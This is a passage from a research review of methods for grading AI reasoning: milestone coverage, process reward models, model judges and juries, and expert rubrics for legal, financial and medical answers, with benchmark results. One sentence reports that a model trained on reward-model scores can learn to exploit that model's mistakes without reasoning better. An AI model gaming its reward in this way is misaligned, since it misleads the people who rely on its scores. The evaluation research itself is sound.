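Milestone coverage can penalise a correct response that uses a different method. In the reactor problem, a model could calculate that the liquid must stay in the tank for 0.80 ÷ 0.305 ≈ 2.62 seconds, then multiply by the flow of 7.2 L/s to get 18.9 L. This is standard engineering, but the response scores 3/4 because it never calculates 5.76 mol/s.

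A real response from the evaluation lost more credit on a question that gave a formula for a fluid's velocity and asked for the vorticity, a measure of local rotation, at a certain point. The reference solution calculates two derivatives at that point, −1.3 and 2.6, and subtracts the first from the second to get 3.9. The model instead simplified the expression to 3x and then substituted x = 1.3, which also gives 3.9 and is arguably neater. It scored 1/3 because the two derivative values it skipped still counted in the denominator, even though the judge correctly ruled that the model didn't need them.

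Leaving out unneeded milestones would fix this case, but the judge has to recognise them. When experts reviewed milestones that the judge had ruled missing, they found in about a third of their readings that the model's route did not need them. *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out structural analyses, has a similar limitation because its developers can't guarantee that a reference covers every equivalent solution.

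Coverage can also reward the mistake that made an answer wrong. In another question, Qwen3-235B-2507 had to calculate the viscosity of sulfur hexafluoride gas at 430 K from a given formula, the molar mass in grams per mole and the molecule's diameter in ångströms (1 ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ metres). The constant in the formula works only with those units, but the model converted them to kilograms and metres, which is usually good practice. Its last division should then have given about 6.8 × 10¹³, an absurd viscosity. The model instead wrote 6.762 × 10⁻⁵, which looks plausible but is about three times the correct value of 2.139 × 10⁻⁵.

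The arithmetic check flagged that division, and the answer check marked the result wrong. But the response got credit for three of the seven milestones: the mass multiplied by the temperature, the square of the diameter, and the denominator of the formula. The first matched because the program allows for a factor of 1,000 between units, and the judge accepted the other two. Those allowances are generally sensible, but here they gave credit for the conversions that caused the error.

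Two of the other milestones were steps towards calculating the collision integral, a quantity the question had already supplied. A perfect response would not need these steps, so it would probably score 5/7.

Gull and colleagues accept that coverage measures how much of the reference route a model displays, not how soundly it reasons. That seems right, and it makes the table's average scores hard to interpret. Coverage of 90% could mean that a model reasons badly in a tenth of its work, or that it always reasons soundly but sometimes skips a line. The high figures in the table's last column suggest that the second explanation is closer to the truth for the leading models. Coverage is probably more useful for examining a single wrong answer, because an engineer can start looking for the error at the first missing milestone.

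### Flaws behind correct answers

The researchers tested their checks on 300 responses by five other models. Experts labelled every step and judged whether each response's reasoning was sound overall. The overall judgments almost always matched whether the final answer was right. This agreement may look stronger than it is because the sample, like FinChain's, mixed weak and strong models. However, the step labels also support a link between right answers and sound methods, since 175 of the 178 incorrect steps in responses with correct answers were calculation slips. For this kind of problem, a right answer is therefore good evidence of a right method, much as Yeadon and colleagues found in physics.

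The automatic checks miss most of the incorrect steps in responses with correct answers. Together, the arithmetic check and a model judge that reviews each step found only 36% of them. In a separate measurement, a later version of the arithmetic check found 43% by itself. It can recalculate only expressions it can parse, so it misses errors in calculations that a model describes in words or writes in an unusual way.

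In the main evaluation, the arithmetic check flagged a calculation in up to 23.2% of a model's correct answers. Experts reviewed 189 flags on responses from all eleven models and confirmed 171 as real slips, so false alarms are a minor problem. The true share of correct answers with a slip is probably higher than the flag rate because the check misses many slips. But a slip can be as small as a wrong last digit, and the flag rate also depends on how much arithmetic a model writes out. The rate is therefore a poor way to rank models and does not measure how many correct answers are unsupported.

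Conceptual errors behind correct answers were too rare to test the checks on, so the researchers introduced them into 60 sound responses by changing the stated rule in one step without changing any numbers. One response concerned the flow of water in a rectangular channel, which depends on the hydraulic radius. This is the area of the flow divided by the length of wall and bed the water touches. The original step was R = A / P = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m. The altered step gave the rule as R = P / A but kept the same numbers.

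The automatic checks that work without a model judge caught none of the 60 altered rules, because every milestone, calculation and final answer was still correct. The altered rules are artificial, and models seem to make this mistake only rarely on textbook problems. But a wrong rule matters if somebody reuses the written working. An engineer who used R = P / A for the same channel would get 1.157 instead of 0.864 and overestimate the flow by about 22%.

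Model judges can catch some of these errors because they read the words as well as the numbers. The researchers showed four judges each altered step alone and, separately, the original. Grok 4.6 caught 22 of the 60 errors, GPT-5 caught 20, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 8. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the judge in the main evaluation, caught 16 of the 51 for which it returned a verdict. None of the judges flagged an original step as wrong. They did much better on 60 other steps in which the researchers had changed a single digit, each catching between 43 and 52.

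## Using models to judge reasoning step by step

To grade a language model's reasoning, a developer can train another model, called a process reward model, on steps labelled right or wrong. An evaluator can instead give a general-purpose model written instructions for checking a solution, as Gull and colleagues did with their four judges.

### Training a model to score steps

A process reward model reads a question and the steps so far, then estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) gives a simple formula for turning these probabilities into a score for the whole solution:

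solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a model subtracts the wrong way round in the last step of the Garmin question, and its three steps score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.30. The solution's score is the product of these, 0.28. The product also shrinks as a solution gets longer, so the formula works best for comparing solutions of similar length.

The same method works on text without calculations. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) includes a note written by a language model that lists ibuprofen, an ice pack, a heat wrap and a neck brace as treatment for a patient with neck strain. The language model had invented treatments, and the reward model gave that step a score of 0.0067. In the best note used for comparison, every step scored above 0.5.

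In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for labelling steps. They trained reward models on identical sets of mathematical solutions, labelling either every step or only the whole solution. Step labels produced clearly better reward models at every training set size. To limit the cost, they used a larger process reward model to supply the step labels. Its labels for whole solutions also worked better than labels from an answer key, which accepts correct answers even when the reasoning doesn't support them. They caution that their dataset may exaggerate this weakness.

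Human step labels are expensive, so some developers estimate them. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes Math-Shepherd, which needs no human step labels. A program has a model finish a partial solution several times, and the label for the latest step is the share of attempts whose final answer matches the key. If six of eight attempts that continue from the first step of the Garmin solution reach −399.7, that step's label is 0.75.

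Such a label measures whether the model can still get the right answer from that step. A false step gets a good label if the model usually recovers from it or reaches the right answer by a shortcut. This problem is much worse with multiple-choice questions. If a step counts as good when any of eight attempts reaches the right answer, random guessing among four options would produce a good label about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸).

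Prompted judges need no step labels, and they did better in early tests. ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) summarises the results as showing that process reward models did worse than prompted models and typically failed on problems harder than the school and competition sets they had trained on.

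The gap between process reward models and prompted language models was still wide in 2026 on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems. The usual score is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps flagged and the share of correct steps accepted, so a coin flip scores 50. The Hard2Verify paper reports scores between 35 and 60 for the strongest process reward models. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.9 for a prompted GPT-5.4.

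Developers still use process reward models in training, where a score for every step is useful. But *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on those scores can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes without reasoning any better.

### Finding clinical errors

In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of grader on medical reasoning. They started with correct step-by-step solutions and had language models insert errors of 14 types, such as an altered number, a missed safety check or an invented finding. One altered solution includes an invented result for AFP, a tumour marker in the blood, and relies on it in two later steps, but still reaches the correct diagnosis.

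The test had 6,500 questions and 113,910 labelled steps after 86 physicians reviewed it. Two physicians independently labelled a sample and agreed on 84.7% of steps. Cohen's kappa was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A physician's correction counted only if at least two of three language models supported it, and the researchers dropped 1,600 questions whose corrections failed this vote. Those questions probably include many errors that physicians notice but models miss, so the test may overstate how well models judge reasoning.

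The main score, PRMScore, averages two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct steps. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 20 prompted judges, at 75.4%. A small process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on 6,870 further questions reached 86.6%. But it had an advantage, because the same procedure produced the errors in both its training questions and the test.

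| Grader | Wrong steps found | Correct steps accepted | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained process reward model | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6% |
| Meditron3-8B, prompted | 9.7% | 96.4% | 46.8% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0% |
| Accepting every step | 0% | 100% | 38.5% |

QwQ-32B found more errors than the trained model, but only because it flagged nearly every step. Its total score was about what a grader would get by accepting every step.

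Even the trained model found only 53.4% of the errors caused by a missing prerequisite and 68.8% of the missed safety checks, compared with 97.5% of altered numbers. A missing step can't be scored, so the grader has to notice that a later step lacks support. Including examples of missed safety checks in the training data raised detection of that error by 20 points but also caused a few more false alarms.

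Training in one field carries over poorly to some others. The best mathematical process reward model found only 31.7% of the clinical errors. In *BioPRM* (2026), a model trained on laboratory protocols had an average precision of 84.2% at finding wrong steps, while *VersaPRM* (2025), trained on synthetic reasoning from many fields, scored 35.1%. The protocol errors were again artificial, so the specialised model had a similar advantage from being tested on familiar kinds of errors.

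### Judges that cannot solve the problem

For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers. In one, a company leases telephones for two years from April 2023 for payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000, and the model has to show the effect on the 2023 accounts. Accounting rules allow a simplified treatment for low-value items, under which the $21,000 total is spread evenly over the lease. This gives an expense of $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months of 2023. The company has paid $3,000 of that, so it records the remaining $4,875 as owed. A judge unaware of the simplified treatment could easily mark this answer wrong.

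The professionals graded six models' responses to these questions, and other annotators graded responses to 40 questions in mathematics and reasoning. Five of the models then served as judges. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference and chose the better of two responses, its kappa with the experts was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it couldn't. Expert-written references restored much of the lost agreement. With these references, even the small model Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o could without them.

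Giving a judge a wrong reference answer is worse than giving it none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' kappa was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. The risk of a wrong reference is real, since Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for a popular benchmark and found that 15 were incorrect or had invalid reasoning.

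The best judges of late 2026 can solve many more problems than GPT-4o, but small judges still have the same difficulty. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on questions about a type of solar cell. Without the answer key, one judge accepted 58% of wrong answers. A model with a true accuracy of 20.4% would have scored 62.1% under that judge.

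Evaluators can correct for a judge's bias by having experts grade some of the same responses. But *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The newest models are the most likely to be graded by such a judge.

One precaution is to make the judge solve the problem before it reads the response's conclusion, as *GRACE* (2026), a Canadian law dataset, requires. This stops the response from influencing the judge but doesn't give the judge knowledge it lacks. Reference answers can cause other errors. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which covers Korean statutes, a judge given official answers agreed with people 88.3% of the time. In many of its mistakes, it marked down responses for including correct details that a short official answer had left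 out.

### Giving the judge an expert's steps

A reference can contain the reasoning as well as the answer. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions from public medical datasets. Two physicians independently wrote out the reasoning for each question step by step, and a third settled disagreements.

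The judge, GPT-4o-mini, takes one expert step at a time and decides whether the response as a whole supports it. The score for a question is

coverage = expert steps that the response supports ÷ all expert steps

and a model's score is its average over the 500 questions. For the man back from Cancun, an expert might write four steps: his symptoms and white blood cells suggest an inflamed urethra, the negative culture makes the usual bacteria unlikely, unprotected sex suggests a sexually transmitted infection, and chlamydia doesn't grow in a routine culture. A response that leaves out the last step scores 0.75. Unlike FinChain's score, coverage doesn't depend on the order of the steps or on how a model divides them.

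The researchers also tried a judge that was not given the expert steps. It had to estimate how many steps a question required, then count how many of them the response contained.

| | Judge with expert steps | Judge without them |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with experts' scores, across twelve models | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Agreement with experts' ranking of the models (Kendall's tau) | 0.88 | 0.06 |
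| Range of model scores (experts: 0.45 to 0.76) | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

A judge that sets its own requirements will tend to base them on the steps it has just read, which would explain why it gave every model a high score.

The comparison may overstate the benefit of the expert steps. Zhou and colleagues describe the experts sometimes as deciding for themselves which steps a question requires and sometimes as looking for the steps already written. If the experts looked for the written steps, they used the same checklist as the judge, which would raise their agreement with it.

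GPT-4o-mini graded the responses in 52 minutes for $0.80, while the experts needed about 62 hours. The choice of judge matters, because very small models gave the same responses much higher scores than larger models did.

### Better reasoning scores with worse answers

OpenAI's o3 answered 69.2% of the questions correctly, the most of the twelve models. MedGemma-27B, a much smaller medical model from Google, answered only 38.4% correctly, but the experts gave it the highest reasoning score, 0.759. Zhou and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not adequately measure medical reasoning, because models reached some right answers through flawed reasoning and some wrong answers through partly valid reasoning.

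MedGemma's two figures are compatible. Suppose an answer is right only if every necessary step is present, and each step is present 75.9% of the time. The model would then answer 44% of three-step questions and 33% of four-step questions correctly. A model with high coverage can therefore still give many wrong answers, because the missing step may be the one that decides the diagnosis.

The comparison with o3 is more doubtful. OpenAI doesn't release o3's full reasoning, so the graders could see only the explanation in its response. They apparently saw exploratory text from some open models, because in one published grading error, the judge credited Qwen3-32B with an idea the model later rejected. A model that writes out more of its thinking has more chances to mention an expert's step. Coverage also doesn't penalize false statements. A response could contain every expert step, add a serious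 error, choose the wrong drug and still score 1.

The accuracy figures have weaknesses too. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the questions were in MedGemma's training data, and its accuracy was lower on questions that seemed to be in no model's training data. Its overall accuracy, though low, may therefore be inflated. But a program extracted the final answers with fixed patterns and may have missed some of MedGemma's, which would make its measured accuracy too low.

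On balance, the reversal is a stronger reason to doubt coverage than accuracy as a way to rank models. A doctor could not safely follow a model that gets 62% of hard questions wrong, however many true statements it makes. But o3's accuracy doesn't establish that its reasoning was sound. Physicians could learn more by looking for the first false step in MedGemma's wrong answers and checking how many of o3's right answers lack a valid argument.

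### Checking the whole derivation

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can tell when a derivation is valid. They collected 2,530 solutions to university-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. Eighteen experts labelled each solution twice, first for whether the final answer was right and then for whether both the answer and the derivation were. The table shows how often four judges agreed with each label.

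| Judge | Final answer | Answer and derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.5% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 91.6% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning | 89.6% | 78.9% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, trained to compare answers | 88.7% | 73.3% |

The judges are about equally good at checking answers but differ widely in how well they check derivations. The hardest cases are unsupported correct answers, which the researchers call lucky guesses. In their example, a model uses the formula for a circle's circumference, 2πr, to find the area of a circle of radius 2. It gets 4π, which happens to be the correct area.

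CompassVerifier rejected only 4.7% of the lucky guesses in the benchmark. The best of the eight judges tested, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, rejected 45.9%. It might do better on ordinary solutions, because the researchers had run it eight times on every candidate solution and kept only those on which it contradicted itself. The test didn't include the strongest judges in the table.

Wang and colleagues also report that 16.98% of responses were lucky guesses in a different sample, made up of various models' responses to 2,500 prompts. This is a share of all responses, including wrong ones, so the share among correct answers must be higher. If the models answered 60% correctly, for example, about 28% of their correct answers would be lucky guesses.

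The researchers then used judges to train models. In one experiment, they used GPT-OSS-120B to reward either every right answer or only right answers with a sound derivation. The stricter reward raised average scores on seven benchmarks from 37.1% to 41.7% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 43.2% to 47.1% for one with 14 billion. But the larger model's score on one science benchmark fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. The experiment shows that checking derivations can produce more right answers, but not that the trained models reasoned more soundly, because all seven benchmarks score final answers.

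In a second experiment, they trained the same two models with five different judges. A judge's accuracy on PRIME closely predicted the trained models' average scores, with an R² (the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for) of 0.937 for the smaller model and 0.920 for the larger. But five judges are few, and skill at judging derivations may not be the cause, since judges that are better at this are generally also better at checking final answers. When CompassVerifier, the specialised answer checker, is left out, accuracy on final answers alone predicts the smaller model's results just as well, with an R² of 0.96 compared with 0.95 for accuracy on PRIME.

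### Using several judges

The *Reasoning Jury* system uses several models to try to catch defects that a single judge misses. Each model independently lists the defects in a solution, giving the step, the severity and a quotation for each. The models then debate the lists in turns. A moderating model chooses which model responds next and writes up the consensus. The moderator isn't shown the problem or the solution, which is meant to keep it from judging the solution itself.

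A jury of three copies of GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.3 on Hard2Verify, 13 points above the best of the three alone. The run cost $12.35, while Claude Opus 4.6 judging by itself cost $79.13 and scored 73.7. A jury adds little to a judge that is already strong. Adding four more models to GPT-5.4 raised its score only from 83.9 to 84.4. In finance, the panel of judges in *SECQUE* (2025) agreed with people better than a single judge did, but by at most 4%.

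Most of the jury's gain seems to come from pooling the lists, not from the debate. Flagging every step that any juror had flagged did almost as well as debate in most panels, and better in two of the six. Majority voting did much worse, finding only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps, because jurors seldom flag the same step. Ren and colleagues' solution-hacking detector avoids this problem by having its models vote on the whole solution.

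Wang and colleagues also ran a jury on 1,920 solutions to competition problems. It flagged 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers, but also 505 of the 1,536 with right answers. Nobody checked how many of those 505 contained an error, so 505 can't be taken as a count of unsupported answers.

Agreement between model judges is also a poor substitute for agreement with experts, and it varies with what the models are judging. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a finance benchmark, two judges ranked one set of responses almost identically for accuracy, with a correlation of 0.944. Their rankings for the clarity and relevance of business briefs had little or no correlation.

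### Judging without a reference

A hospital using a model on a new patient has no expert solution to compare the model's answer with. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that when model judges rate a single response without a reference, their scores vary from run to run and cluster near the top of the scale.

*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found similar leniency in medicine. Two physicians labelled 305 statements in a model's recommendations for 40 real cases in children's urology. Eight judges accepted most of the sound statements but caught only 4% to 43% of the problematic ones. The physicians used a strict standard, counting hedged or partly true statements as problematic.

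Kohli and colleagues propose asking the model only whether earlier statements in the response support each new one. A program then traces the support backwards and accepts a statement only if the chain leads back to the facts of the case. This raised balanced F1 for the open model Qwen3-30B from 7.9 to 54.9.

However, this method's best score was 57.7, hardly better than the 56.8 that GPT-5.4 mini scored as an ordinary judge or the 50 expected from a coin flip. This is partly because sound medical reasoning uses knowledge from outside the case. "Chlamydia doesn't grow in a routine culture" is true and relevant, but nothing in the patient's history implies it, so the program could reject it. The program could also accept a false conclusion that follows from a false statement, because it checks whether a claim is supported, not whether it is true.

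Asking the judge a more specific question may help more. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) concerns explanations of why a system denied a request. Fixed rules decided the requests, so the researchers could compute whether changing the facts named in an explanation would reverse the decision. Three judges rated whether the reasons were correct, and their ratings barely separated explanations that passed this test from the rest (0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance). When asked whether changing exactly those facts would get the request allowed, one judge scored 0.96. Rubrics similarly break a general question about quality into specific criteria.

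### Why a proof checker cannot do the job

In formal mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof with certainty. It accepts a proof only if each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* gives a short proof that "if A, then B implies A" holds for any two statements. The proof assumes A, then B. A is still true, so B implies A. That conclusion depends only on assuming A, so if A is true, B implies A. The program checks these steps without using the meanings of A and B, and fluent writing can't hide a gap from the check. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem they wanted to solve.

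Most professional reasoning doesn't have this form. Kohli and colleagues note that medicine, law and science often require abductive reasoning, which goes from incomplete evidence to a plausible explanation. Chlamydia is the most likely cause of the man's symptoms, but it doesn't follow logically from them. One more test result could overturn the diagnosis, whereas adding premises to a valid proof never makes it invalid. To check the diagnosis by machine, someone would have to write down all the relevant medical knowledge and how strongly each finding supports each disease.

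Law has written rules, but people disagree about how to apply them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Human examiners found that the models could quote legal provisions but made basic errors when applying them to a dispute. A model judge gave grades that differed substantially from the examiners'.

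Programs can still check the parts of professional work that follow fixed rules. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts such checks with process reward models, which only predict whether a step is right. In the Garmin solution, a program can check the division, but deciding whether the divisor was suitable takes accounting judgment.

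## Expert rubrics in law, finance and medicine

Experts can supply in advance much of the judgment that grading requires. They write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for responses to a particular question, and a language model then decides whether a response meets each criterion. This method suits work such as legal memos and treatment plans, which have no single correct answer.

### How a rubric becomes a score

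Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) believe their *PRBench* is the largest public rubric benchmark for law and finance. A group of 182 professionals wrote its 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The lawyers all had law degrees, and each finance expert had a master's degree, a Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years of experience. About 30% of the tasks are conversations with several turns.

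Each task has 10 to 30 criteria. A criterion has to be either true or false of a response, cover only one point, and contain everything the judge needs to apply it. The expert first picks one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a whole-number weight between −10 and +10, excluding 0. Negative weights are for things a good response should not contain. For example, "The response discusses IRC Section 355" has a negative weight for a question where that section of the US tax code is irrelevant.

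Suppose a company asks how the United States would tax it for selling a subsidiary's shares for cash. Section 355 covers handing a subsidiary's shares to the parent company's own shareholders, so it doesn't apply. A short rubric might look like this, with one response marked against it:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the company owes tax on its gain | +10 | Yes |
| Calculates the gain as the price minus the shares' tax basis | +8 | Yes |
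| Mentions that state taxes may also apply | +4 | No |
| Asks whether the company has past losses to set against the gain | +3 | No |
| Discusses Section 355 | −5 | Yes |

The usual formula comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark:

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights

This response scores (10 + 8 − 5) ÷ 25 = 0.52. Without the digression on Section 355, it would have scored 0.72. A response that only discussed Section 355 would score −0.2. Akyürek and colleagues average the scores over all tasks and clip the result to the range 0 to 1.

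They use a different formula to compare categories of criteria, such as accuracy and the handling of uncertainty. It measures where a response's total falls between the lowest and highest possible totals, which are −5 and 25 in this example. The same response would get (13 + 5) ÷ 30 = 0.60, so category scores look better than overall scores for the same response.

### PRBench's judge and its scores

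Independent experts reviewed the criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them. This supports the criteria on the lists but is weaker evidence that the lists are complete, because the reviewers judged one existing criterion at a time.

The judge is o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Akyürek and colleagues tested it on two models' responses to 101 tasks. According to Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, the judge agreed with human experts on 80.2% of verdicts, while two experts agreed with each other on 79.6%. The judge seems about as reliable as a second expert. But the experts disagreed on about one verdict in five, or about three of the 16 criteria on a typical finance rubric. Random disagreements mostly cancel out over hundreds of tasks, so they affect a single response's score more than a model's average.

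In November 2025, the best scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the "Hard" half of the tasks, they were 0.39 and 0.37. These scores are lower partly because the researchers chose the tasks on which the tested models had the lowest average scores.

The top score on the legal tasks has since risen to about 61 out of 100. The table shows some of the models on Scale AI's current leaderboard.

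| Model | Score on legal tasks |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 49.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.0 |
| o3 | 48.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 43.1 |

Surprisingly, some newer models score below older ones. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, scores below o3, which came out in early 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scores almost ten points below its predecessor, although it ran at a lower reasoning setting. It seems more likely that the scores partly reflect how many side issues a model raises than that newer models have become worse at giving legal advice. In the tax example, a response that gave only the right answer would lose 7 of the 25 points for leaving out state taxes and past losses.

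Length alone does not earn a high score, though. In the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models scored below the best models despite writing nearly twice as much. Comparing the lengths and omissions of o3's and GPT-6.2 Astra's responses would help explain the current ranking.

Akyürek and colleagues also report that models did relatively well at following instructions and being practically useful, but poorly on accuracy, professional diligence and process transparency. Process transparency, a category in the finance rubrics, concerns whether a reader can follow and audit the work. The researchers write that models often reach correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning.

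A low transparency score is weaker evidence of poor reasoning than a false step is. A response that doesn't state its assumed discount rate fails a criterion that requires it, even if the model chose the rate carefully. The omission is still a defect for an auditor, who has to document the basis for a conclusion.

### How bar examiners weigh reasons against conclusions

Competent lawyers can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts, so the profession's own exams give marks for the argument as well as the result. In Thailand, examiners mark essays in the national bar exam on an official scale from 0 to 10, which Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, set out as follows:

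| Quality of reasoning | Conclusion matches the official answer | Conclusion differs |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | – |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | – |

An essay with a correct conclusion but unusable reasoning gets at most 1 mark, while one with a wrong conclusion but good reasoning can get up to 4. Final-answer accuracy would give full credit to the first essay and none to the second. The conclusion still matters a lot, since good reasoning earns 7 or 8 marks if the conclusion matches the official answer. Candidates need roughly half marks to pass, so someone who argues well for a defensible conclusion that the examiners rejected would fall short on that question.

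Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three trained examiners and 26 model judges mark the same 15 essays. On ten of the essays, the examiners agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Three leading model judges agreed with each other equally well.

The other five essays answered a question about a director's authority to bind a company. In three of them, the candidate reached the right conclusion from the general rule but did not cite the good-faith exception that decides the matter. The official scale has no rule for marking such essays. Two examiners gave them 6 to 8 marks, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 model judges, 22 scored in or near the first two examiners' range, and none consistently scored in the third's.

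Three essays and one strict examiner can't show how often this happens or whether the strict reading is better. But the study does identify a risk in choosing whichever model judge agrees best with the average examiner. Developers who do this will tend to reject any judge that takes a minority view, and the remaining judges will agree with each other because of how they were selected.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) applies the Thai scale to 1,670 questions from court decisions. Three language models score each answer, and the median is used. With a tool for searching the law, the best of 33 models averages 7.78 on 500 held-out questions, and the best open-weight model averages 6.39.

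One of their experiments shows that this kind of marking can reveal gaps in legal reasoning that a check of the verdict would barely detect. They gave 13 open-weight models the legal sections that each court had relied on, using either the text in force at the time or today's text. Some of these sections have since been repealed, so today's text contains nothing to apply. On those cases, the correct historical text raised the share of verdicts that matched the court's by only 4.5 percentage points. But among answers with a matching verdict, it raised the average score by 0.95 points out of 10, because the models often reached the court's verdict without the law behind it.

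### Issue trees and ordered steps

Legal rubrics can be drawn from court judgments, which already list the questions that decided each case, so an expert doesn't have to write every rubric from scratch. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, used a language model to turn 24,406 Korean judgments into trees of issues, and corrected the 300 in the test set by hand. In their benchmark, LEGIT, a model reads the facts and the claim, predicts the court's order, and explains its reasoning.

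In one case, a beneficiary sued an insurer that had refused to pay out after a man's death. The claim depended on whether the death was an insured accident, which depended on whether it was sudden, fortuitous and external. Whether it was external depended on whether the man had choked or died from an existing condition. The court dismissed the claim.

LEGIT awards up to 10 points for a response:

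- 5 points if the predicted order is correct
- 2/N points for each issue that the response covers
- 3/N points for each issue that it covers and decides correctly

N is the number of issues in the tree, not counting the claim itself. Suppose there are four: whether the death was an insured accident, and whether it was sudden, fortuitous and external. A response that predicts dismissal and says only that the death was not an insured accident scores 5 + 2/4 + 3/4 = 6.25. Another response examines all four issues but decides that the man choked, as OpenAI's o3 did in this case. It therefore gets two issues and the court's order wrong, and scores 0 + 2 + 6/4 = 3.5.

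Half of a LEGIT score is final-answer accuracy, so a correct order with no reasoning would score 5 out of 10, compared with at most 1 on the Thai scale. It is usually easy to see whether an order matches, which probably helps explain why two groups of lawyers agreed so closely on the scores, with an alpha of 0.87. Agreement between the lawyers and GPT and Gemini judges was lower, at 0.62 to 0.74. The model judges were more lenient, often accepting a legal concept that was similar to the right one but not the same.

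The best of the twelve models tested, GPT-4.1, scored 5.71. All twelve date from 2025 or earlier, so this says little about current models.

Lee and colleagues left out cases where the outcome depends on a judge's discretion, such as those over the amount of compensation for pain and suffering. LEGIT therefore covers the part of law that comes closest to having one right answer. It also gives no credit for a good argument that does not appear in the judgment.

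The order of the steps matters in some legal questions. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 850 questions on Chinese legal practice and about 12,500 grading criteria. One question concerns a claim that a furniture company copied images the plaintiff had made with an AI tool. The response must establish that copyright protects the images before discussing whether the company infringed it. A response that reverses these steps gets no points for its reasoning.

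The rule makes sense because nobody can infringe a copyright that doesn't exist. But it could also penalize a sound response that first explains why the designs are too different to count as copies, then adds that the images may not be protected anyway. Either point would defeat the claim, so their order doesn't affect the conclusion.

Leading models scored 6 to 8 points lower on reasoning when questions had ordered steps. Shi and colleagues conclude that ordered logic is harder for models. The ordered questions may also be harder in other ways, and models may have lost some of the points for layout.

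They also give an example meant to show that a rubric can expose flawed reasoning behind a plausible answer. The question is about a couple who divorced on paper, continued to live together and won a lottery. A judge without a rubric gave one response 76.5 out of 80, while a judge with the rubric gave it 49. Under the rubric, the response got full marks for its conclusion and 24 out of 30 for its analysis. Of the 31 points it lost, 15 were for missing statutes and 10 for missing facts. The lower score therefore mostly reflects omissions, which matter to a client, rather than bad reasoning.

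PLawBench also has 60 questions in which the client's story omits important facts, and the model earns points by asking for them. For example, it can earn three points by asking whether a particular person signed a loan agreement. Ordinary exam questions, such as the one about the man back from Cancun, don't test this skill. GPT-5.2 scored highest on the 60 PLawBench questions, at 79.6%.

### Law exams marked against a model answer or by professors

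A cheaper alternative is to have the judge compare a response with a professor's reference answer instead of a list of criteria. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,537 questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich, including 2,841 that need a written answer. Three language models grade each written answer, and the lowest score counts, to offset judges' leniency towards their own or related models. GPT-5 scored highest of the 35 models, with 70.2 out of 100.

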